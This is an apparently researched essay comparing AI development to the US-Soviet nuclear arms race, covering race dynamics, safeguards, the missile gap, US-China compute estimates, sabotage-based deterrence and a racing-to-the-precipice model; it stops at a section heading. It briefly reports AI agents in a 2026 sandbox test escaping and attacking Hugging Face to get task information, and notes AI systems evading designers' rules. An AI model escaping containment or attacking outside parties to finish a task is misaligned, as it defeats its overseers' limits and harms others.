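# AI Development and the Nuclear Arms Race: Competitive Pressure, Loosened Safeguards and Trust

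## What is being compared: two races, their safeguards and their observers

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people compare this to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some use the comparison to urge speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Others draw on the same history to urge restraint, and want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*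 (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Some draw on the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one, others on the Cold War treaties or the regulation of power stations.

### Arms races and races with a finish line

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military power, each largely in response to the other. Reference works usually define it in similarly general terms; *Arms Race and Disarmament*, for instance, describes peacetime competition between states for military superiority. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test based on military budgets, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) later applied it to AI. Under Wallace's test, two states of roughly comparable strength must both raise military spending abnormally fast, and their rivalry, rather than domestic politics,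 must drive the increase. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the superpowers' arms race during the Cold War.

The 2021 article concluded that American military spending on AI failed the test because it came to about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is no guide to 2026, and it is weak evidence even for its own date because it shows only how large spending was, while the test concerns how fast spending grows.

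An arms race has no built-in end, because each side wants to be ahead and a lead lasts only until the other side responds. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 13 arms races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Federation of American Scientists noted that by 1987 the superpowers' nuclear race was already the longest of them.

A patent race does have a finish. Firms compete to invent the same thing, and the law gives the winner a monopoly on it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patents for the telephone, and Bell got the patent. Economists' models usually give the whole prize to one firm, and in some early models a firm that falls even slightly behind drops out at once. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified real patent races by searching US records for pairs of applications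 that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. About one patent in ten came out of such a race, and the outcomes were less clear-cut than in the models. The patent office typically keeps an application secret for 18 months and takes about three years to decide on it, so a firm can keep racing after it has lost. The loser can still use what it learned, and the largest firms win and lose about equally often.

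People disagree about whether AI competition has a finish line. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, describes it as an "infinite game" with no dramatic finish, according to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* Others see a finish line in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and some of them think that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else for good. Nobody has shown which view is right, but what competitors believe already affects how they behave. A company that expects the contest to run for decades sees less to lose in coming second this year.

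Hatz found that most scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. They accept the term more readily for military uses of AI, and many prefer "technology race" for the wider competition.

Racing can do harm even without a weapon or a finish line. It does so through *race dynamics*, the incentives that make competitors go faster, or take less care, than they would if all could slow down together. For example, a developer might skip a week of testing because a competitor launches on Monday. The term does not cover a developer that hurries because customers are waiting and would hurry just as much without a competitor. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of rivalry between states, addresses the same problem at a larger scale by examining when states put a technology to use before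 they have learned how to limit its risks.

### The company race and the state race

"The AI race" can mean either of two contests, and arguments about it often slide from one to the other.

One race is among *frontier developers*, the companies building AI models at or near the most capable level. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The historian Niall Ferguson counts around five frontier developers in the United States: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. When Ferguson (2026) was writing *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Anthropic was filing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion.

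In late 2026 these companies are still racing, though some of their leaders say they would like to go slower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges rivals to "pace the frontier" by slowing down voluntarily so that regulators can catch up. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth doubts that they can, because each company must assume that the others might cheat. There has still been some restraint. Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. War on the Rocks calls such steps modest.

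The other contest is between the United States and China. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America is leading. The lead seems to be a matter of months. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run or adapt the models. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this openness has kept Chinese developers close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. In the first months of 2026 it averaged four months on a general index of ability, according to the research group Epoch AI. For skill at cyberattack and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The two figures measure different abilities, so the larger one does not mean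 that the gap has grown, and neither covers models that companies have not made available to the public. Huang has said that China is only "nanoseconds" behind, but he sells chips and was arguing against limits on exporting them.

Observers disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign of it and worry that American talk of a race could bring one about. The military rivalry is clearer. In September 2025, China showed off drones that can fly alongside fighter jets at a parade in Beijing. According to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed American firms to speed up, and a factory in Ohio began production three months early. Here each side is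 arming in response to the other, as the ordinary definition of an arms race requires.

The two contests also differ in who could stop them. Congress could in principle bind all five American companies with one law, and none would fall behind the others by obeying it. No authority can bind the American and Chinese governments in that way, so both would have to agree to any common limit and continue to agree to it.

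### The nuclear rivalry in brief

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt that Germany might be building a uranium bomb. The Manhattan Project followed, and in 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb and dropped two on Japan. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Both countries then built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. They paused nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and in 1963 joined Britain in banning all tests except those underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most other states gave up the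 right to build nuclear weapons. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 and restricted missile defences; *Arms Control and Arms Race* points out that each side also hoped to restrain the other more than itself. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 reduced the arsenals. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended the same year without an agreed text, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

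### Safeguards and rollbacks

A *safeguard* is a test, restriction, security measure, promise or law meant to keep a dangerous technology from causing harm. Nuclear specialists use the word more narrowly, for the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into bombs, but a comparison with AI requires the broader sense.

American officials use "surety" to mean that no nuclear weapon goes off by accident, falls into the wrong hands or is launched without a valid order. Armed guards and devices that block unauthorised use help ensure this. Between states, the safeguards are test bans, limits on the number of weapons and inspections to verify compliance. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, the Cold War rivals even shared some safety technology to make accidental or unauthorised use less likely.

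AI safeguards are newer, and mostly run by the companies. Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. They limit who can use the strongest models and guard the weights against theft. They run risky experiments in a "sandbox", a sealed computing environment with no route to the internet. Several have published policies on what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Governments add laws and, sometimes, requests. For example, a June 2026 executive order asks some American companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release.

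Surety is harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state keeps its weapons to itself, whereas an AI company makes money by getting as many people as possible to use its models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.

A *rollback* occurs when a party removes or weakens a safeguard it had in force or had promised, or makes that safeguard conditional. Examples include Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy and the end of the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium. Governments also roll back public rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the picture of an arms race helps them justify doing so because it offers a clear enemy and the hope of outright victory.

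Some cases are borderline under the definition of a rollback. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, inside a sandbox. The agents escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. This was not a rollback, because the safeguard failed without anyone deciding to loosen it. The June executive order was milder than the version planned for May, but softening a draft before signing is a rollback only if someone had promised the stricter text. New START is harder to classify because a safeguard disappeared, but the treaty had reached its end date, and its expiry alone broke no promise.

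### Whose trust might change

*Trust* here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use: the probability an observer gives to a party keeping its restraint when it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to hold back a model until testing is complete. If no rival is near a release, the developer gives up little by keeping the promise, so keeping it is weak evidence of what the developer would do under pressure. Trust is an observer's estimate of whether the developer will keep the promise when a rival is about to launch and the tests need another month. It does not measure competence. The Hugging Face attack gave people reason to doubt that OpenAI could contain its agents, which is different from doubting that it would keep its word.

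The comparison involves four kinds of observer, who see different things. Two of these are rival developers and rival governments. Developers see one another's published policies, finished products and release dates, but have to guess at the testing behind them. Their conclusions affect whether they keep their own safeguards. Governments also use spies. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Chinese, American and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, but budgets are classified and it remains unclear who is ahead. Unlike missiles, AI cannot be counted from satellite photographs, which makes it harder to assess.

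Staff are the best informed, at least about their own employer. They can object inside the company, or leave and say why. Gulf News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic and alleged that the company was "not acting responsibly". A resignation like that informs people outside the company, but the chief executive still makes the decision. The public sees least and depends mostly on what the others disclose, but it includes the voters and the customers. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president who handles nuclear weapons recklessly.

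Two questions remain open. The first is how far the comparison holds, given that the nuclear race was between two governments building weapons and the AI race involves companies selling a product. The second is whether rollbacks reduce trust among parties who are already racing. The answer isn't obvious, because a rival that never believed a promise has little trust to lose when the promise is withdrawn, though an employee who took the job because of it may lose a great deal.

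## How fear of a rival drives a race, and how far AI fits the nuclear pattern

A government that arms purely to protect itself can still frighten its neighbour into arming too, which leaves both less safe than before. The political scientist John Herz called this the *security dilemma* in 1950. Uncertainty about each other's intentions is enough to cause it, even if neither side wants a war or even a lead.

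In 1978 another political scientist, Robert Jervis, asked why the security dilemma is mild at some times and severe at others. Jervis argued that much depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, a state that waits may lose everything, so it arms early and in a crisis may strike early. It also matters whether outsiders can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A fortress doesn't threaten the neighbours because it cannot move, but a tank division can guard a border or cross it, so they have to prepare for an attack.

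### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and a Quaker, had already put this loop into mathematics in the 1930s. Let x and y be the armaments of two rivals. In the simplest case the rivals are alike, and their armaments change over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country builds up its forces. k measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's forces, and a measures how much the cost of its own forces holds it back. The last term, g, covers whatever would make it arm even if the rival had no forces. Richardson thought mainly of old grievances, but ambition or an arms industry looking for orders would have the same effect.

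Suppose a and g are both 1. The build-up stops when dx/dt is zero, and because the rivals are alike, they stop at the same level. That gives kx − x + 1 = 0, or x = 1/(1 − k). Each side settles at 2 if k is 0.5 and at 10 if k is 0.9, so a reaction less than twice as strong produces arsenals five times as large. The level rises without limit as k approaches 1, and above 1 there is no equilibrium. Each side's reaction to the other then outweighs the restraint from its own costs, and both build faster and faster until something outside the equations stops them.

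It is hard to tell from the size of an arsenal why it was built. Two rivals end up with arsenals of 10 if k is 0.9 and g is 1, but also if k is zero, so that neither side cares what the other does, and g is 10. The two cases can be told apart only when one side changes course. If one rival cuts its forces from 10 to 5 and stays there, the other drifts down to 5.5 in the first case and stays at 10 in the second. The same uncertainty applies to AI, because companies would be building data centres for their customers even without a foreign rival.

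A government that overestimates its rival's forces reacts to the imagined number, which has the same effect as reacting more strongly to the real one, so it raises the effective k. If k is 0.9 and both sides overestimate each other by an eighth, the effective k rises just above 1 and the equilibrium disappears. If k is 0.5, the same mistake moves the equilibrium only from 2 to about 2.3. Misjudgement is therefore most dangerous between rivals who already react strongly to each other. Richardson said that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, and he did not regard them as a law of nature.

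### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, which Germany never built. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee physicists such as Szilard knew how able their former colleagues were but far less about what the German government was doing with the discovery. The government did rather little with it. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. American investigators learned how far behind the Germans were from papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944.

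The fear was reasonable in 1939, when underestimating Germany could have meant a nuclear-armed Hitler. But fear of Germany cannot explain why the project continued at full speed after November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of that year because the original reason for the project had gone, and hardly anyone followed him. By then the programme had more than 100,000 workers and had acquired other purposes, including the war against Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union. Late in life Einstein called signing the letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks.

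A decade later American officials misjudged the Soviet Union, and this case is much better documented. In 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead to another continent, and then used one to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States planned to have far fewer. Critics of President Dwight Eisenhower began to speak of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

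Three later US intelligence estimates, since declassified and published in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, show how the number shrank. In February 1960, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). By September 1961, they had lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*). In 1963, they concluded that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first ICBM, all at one site (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*). The Air Force dissented from the agreed figures, usually in favour of higher ones.

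| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Air Force view | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1963 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| October 1963 | 4 (first-generation missiles, looking back) | – | 105–120 | – |

The 1960 forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times the actual number, not counting a few launchers at the test range.

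The agencies could watch test firings, but they could not see factories or search most of the Soviet Union for bases. According to the CIA account, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them. So they reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and what it ought to want. For part of the 1960 forecast, they worked out how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to cripple American bomber bases. Because Soviet secrecy was so tight, they also decided that a lack of evidence of bases did not mean there were none, so a search that found nothing could no longer lower the forecast. In April 1960 a working group concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only working ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The director of the CIA heard this, but the forecast was still substantially the same at the presidential election in November. British analysts had much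 the same raw intelligence but made a more accurate forecast because they started from different assumptions.

Soviet leaders made the fear worse by boasting. They wanted the political benefit of a large missile force before they had one, and Soviet propaganda encouraged the belief that it already existed.

In 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described an "action-reaction phenomenon" that "fuels an arms race" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), he said that the United States had to assume "a worst plausible case" about Soviet forces and intentions. In Richardson's terms, that means overestimating the rival on purpose. This makes sense for one country, since guessing low might lead to annihilation, but when both countries do it the effective k goes up. By then the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in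 underground launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara estimated that 400 of the warheads would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads.

The missile gap alone cannot explain a force that large, because the agencies had corrected their error in 1961, before most of the force was built. McNamara also blamed a "mad momentum" in weapons development. If a weapon works, he argued, many people press for more of it than anyone needs. An essay in The New York Review of Books held McNamara personally responsible for two decisions that sped up the race and, by his own admission, wasted billions of dollars. Both explanations belong to g rather than k.

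The Soviet reaction does not fit the pattern neatly either. In 1963 the American agencies thought the Soviet Union was willing to accept inferiority for a long time, and it did not seem to be trying to match American numbers. They expected it to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but by the end of that year it had more than 1,000. The agencies had guessed far too high in 1960 and too low in 1963.

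### What Washington and Beijing say, and what they have

American leaders speak openly about winning. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks American and Chinese researchers should talk to each other, but he also said "we want the United States to win", according to TechRadar's *'They have ghost cities, they have ghost data centers too'*.

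Chinese leaders have large ambitions too, though they describe them differently. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly concerns using AI across the economy, and a month earlier Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology executives have played down talk of overtaking the United States.

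Rendall and colleagues give some weight to this difference in tone. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that were normal in the nuclear race. But words alone are weak evidence. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force because they gained by looking strong, and a government that is behind and wants foreign chips may gain by looking harmless. The missile-gap analysts went wrong partly because they assumed the Soviets wanted what, by the analysts' reasoning, they should have wanted. An American who asks "what would we do in China's place?" risks the same mistake.

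Computing power is easier to observe than intentions. Training and running large models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which researchers compare in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. In November 2026 Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chip supplies. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts at about 1.1 million.

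China is short of chips rather than electricity. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, 18 percent of what Colossus 2 in Memphis draws. Colossus 2 also gets about two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too, and Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Huawei's output is currently limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of every advanced AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

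Two buildings are a poor basis for comparing two countries, and estimates for the whole of China are less certain. In the spring of 2026, two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, one counting chips and the other estimating how much computing Chinese users need, separately arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that a fifth of China's AI chips are busy at any moment, and each percentage point of error in that assumption shifts the answer by about 186,000. By October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, including foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Some of the increase is real growth, and some must be disagreement between the estimates.

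Even so, the AI case is very different from the missile gap. Estimates of China's computing power differ by a factor of about two, while the missile forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 35. Americans in 1960 also believed that they were falling behind, whereas the Institute for Progress finds that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. People with a stake in the answer can still confuse the picture. Huang says that China has "enormous" capacity, including data centres that are powered but empty, and that it makes most of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that his chip count appears to include the kind that controls a washing machine.

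American developers have 16 times the training capacity but are only about six and a half months ahead, according to the same study, as summarised in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The study attributes the small lead in large part to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. Missile counts were a fair measure of what people feared, but chips are only an ingredient of AI, so counting them cannot establish how close the other side is. Even a country that knows it has more chips can therefore fear being overtaken, and American worry about AI is mostly of this kind.

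The same numbers look worse from Beijing. China is behind in chips, the United States restricts which ones it can buy, and American leaders say that the winner takes everything. American officials regard export controls as protection, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target is advanced AI itself rather than chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's. Whatever its merits, a policy meant to make the United States safer by permanently limiting a rival to a tenth of its computing power is a clear example of Herz's dilemma. Huawei now says that its next chip for training AI will arrive in early 2027, three quarters sooner than planned. This may be a reaction to American policy, though a company with so many customers waiting would have reason to hurry anyway.

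### The case for and against the analogy

The works that Hatz reviewed usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Hatz defends the analogy on the grounds that nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, and it records what failed. It also shows that serious people once considered drastic measures, which makes it harder to dismiss similar ideas for AI as naive. If a nuclear policy worked for reasons that do not apply to AI, that is worth knowing before anyone copies it.

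This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for believing that AI developers are in a nuclear-style race, because nearly any history could serve the same purposes. One scholar in the review, Joslyn Barnhart, prefers to compare AI to the space race, in which the superpowers competed largely for prestige. We also have only one nuclear arms race to learn from, and nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

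The main differences all alter the security dilemma, though they do not all push in the same direction.

AI is general-purpose, so the chips that train a tutoring program can also train a tool for breaking into computer networks. By Jervis's reasoning this makes fear worse, since a rival cannot tell a civilian data centre from a military one. But AI's commercial uses also mean that most of the build-up would happen without a rival. A country had no commercial reason to own 1,000 Minuteman missiles, whereas the companies filling data centres with chips expect to earn money from them. In Richardson's terms, AI has a very large g, the part of a build-up that does not depend on the rival, and nobody has measured its k, the strength of each side's reaction to the other's build-up.

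Private companies build AI, whereas in the 1940s the American government owned the nuclear laboratories and the bombs, and could decide to stop. Now it has to persuade or compel firms with their own aims, which can lead to disputes. Anthropic lost a contract with the Department of Defense because it objected to certain uses of its models related to autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful. Gibbons, who describes this dispute in War on the Rocks, sees one strong parallel between nuclear weapons and AI in the concentration of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can alone decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uneasy about the president's authority, and members of Congress have tried to limit it. Military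 officers can refuse an unlawful order from a president, but Gibbons finds few such checks on an AI executive.

Developers sell AI technology widely, even to rivals. Anthropic uses the Colossus 2 data centre, whose chips belong to a competitor, SpaceXAI. About 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027 will come from American-designed chips, according to a study summarised by ServerNews. The United States did not sell plutonium to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Trade gives each side something to lose if relations break down, and it lets Washington cut off supply. It also means that a customer the developer has never heard of can use a model to do harm months after its release, whereas a missile does harm when its owner fires it.

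An AI model is easy to copy. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to make the plutonium. Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it the same day on chips they already own. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if the leader kept secrets as strictly as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. If that is right, a lead is worth less than racers suppose, because it will not last. A leader who believes this may still try to use the lead before it disappears.

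AI may also harm the people who build it. A state could lose an AI race, or the race could start a war, but humanity could also lose control of systems far more intelligent than itself, whoever built them. Rendall and colleagues regard this last danger as the only one that earlier arms races did not have. Nuclear weapons endangered their owners too, through accidents and the retaliation they invited, but they have no goals of their own. AI systems already find ways around the rules their designers set, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a much more capable system would pursue the aims its makers intended.

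This last difference is the most fundamental, because the security dilemma assumes that arming makes a country safer, at least until its rival responds. If building superintelligence endangers the builder, a country that races gains no safety even in the short run. A government that believed this would slow down for its own sake, without needing a treaty. The outcome therefore depends on whether governments believe it and whether they fear their rival more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose paper Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They worry that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

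### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also made the best-known attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI. In the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither attacked. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In 2025 the three proposed a counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that such sabotage is fairly easy, and that the major powers are therefore already in this position.

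The idea is attractive because it needs no trust and gives a country that is behind an alternative to racing. But the threat has to work at several points, and critics doubt that it would at most of them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

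One difficulty with sabotaging an AI project is knowing when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a data centre that is training a superintelligence looks from orbit like one that is answering customers' questions. Sabotage might also achieve too little, since an attack could wreck a training run but leave the researchers, their methods and copies of the weights unharmed. Rendall and colleagues accept that cyberattacks are possible but find it unclear whether they would be enough.

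The threat also has to be believable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. Their doubt has a precedent, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, although some Americans urged it to. They allow that this might change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. Deterrence is therefore weakest in the years when it could prevent a race at little risk, and it becomes strongest in the middle of a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

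A state that wants to be safe from sabotage will try to protect its data centres, but under MAIM that protection is itself a threat. The superpowers faced the same problem with missile defences and agreed a treaty to limit them. In another work Hatz reviews, Seth Baum and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of MAIM. They suggest that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. Both proposals borrow the logic of deterrence, but if the threat of retaliation deterred such attacks, MAIM's threat of sabotage would fail.

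### Whether talk of a race creates one

If China is not racing towards superintelligence, American talk of a race could still persuade it to start. Chinese officials might hear that the winner will dominate the world, see the United States spending accordingly, and decide that they must not come second. American officials could then cite China's increased efforts as proof that they were right. In Richardson's equations, this race would start with an imaginary value for y, the rival's effort. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, suspect that some of those actors believe the story and others exaggerate it.

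Some of those who describe AI development as a race gain from doing so. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, which usually supports the argument that rules would slow America down. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects to this use of race talk. Similarly, during the missile gap debate, the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones, while the Army often argued for lower figures. None of these groups was necessarily lying, since people who study a threat for a living, and whose budgets depend on it, can sincerely come to overrate it.

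Many analysts reply that the rivalry is real and that dismissing it as rhetoric is wishful thinking. American and Chinese forces are arming with drones in response to each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends strict export controls by arguing that America's lead is large but could shrink fast. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. A threat may be real even if somebody exaggerates it for gain. The Soviet Union did have ICBMs in 1961, and it had more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

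American policy on H200 chips is also evidence against the idea that Washington acts as if it were in a race to the finish. Since January 2026 the government has been willing to consider licences for H200 sales to China, subject to conditions. A government that expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell its only competitor the means to get there. Rendall and colleagues interpret the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

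The two positions are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. There is good evidence of rivalry over chips and weapons, but little evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence, which is the claim that makes the contest sound as if it must be won by next year. Even a real rivalry does not by itself justify scrapping rules. The case for scrapping a particular rule also depends on whether it would use up more of the lead than it is worth, which can be checked with arithmetic. The 30-day government review requested in the June 2026 executive order would use up less than a sixth of a lead of six and a half months, even if the developer did nothing else while it waited.

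## How the prize for being first weakens caution: models and an experiment

A developer may skip outside review even when it has time for it. Richardson's equations cannot explain that choice, because they describe rivals who arm without end and never have an accident. Since 2013, several researchers have modeled races that have a winner but can also end in disaster. In all these models, competitors can end up taking risks that they would all prefer to avoid.

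### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

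*Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's win. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus its own enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose that one leads by 0.3. The leader can afford more precautions than the follower and still win, but if it takes too many, the follower can get past it by taking fewer. Call the leader's safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value the follower puts on a rival's success. To win, the follower must cut its own safety level to just under s − 0.3, and its expected payoff is then about s − 0.3 too. It accepts defeat as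 long as

s − lead ≤ s × (1 − enmity)

This rearranges to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader gains nothing by being less careful than this limit allows, so it sets its safety level s at the limit, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity.

When enmity between the teams is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5, with the same technology and lead, raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

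In the argument about China, supporters of export controls can cite this formula because a longer lead makes the leader more careful, and supporters of talks can cite it because lower enmity has the same effect. But one policy can change both the lead and enmity. If a restriction doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and the resentment it causes doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5.

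The risk also depends on how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. When skill counts for much more, leads tend to be large and the risk is low, but when it hardly matters, every team drops all its precautions.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

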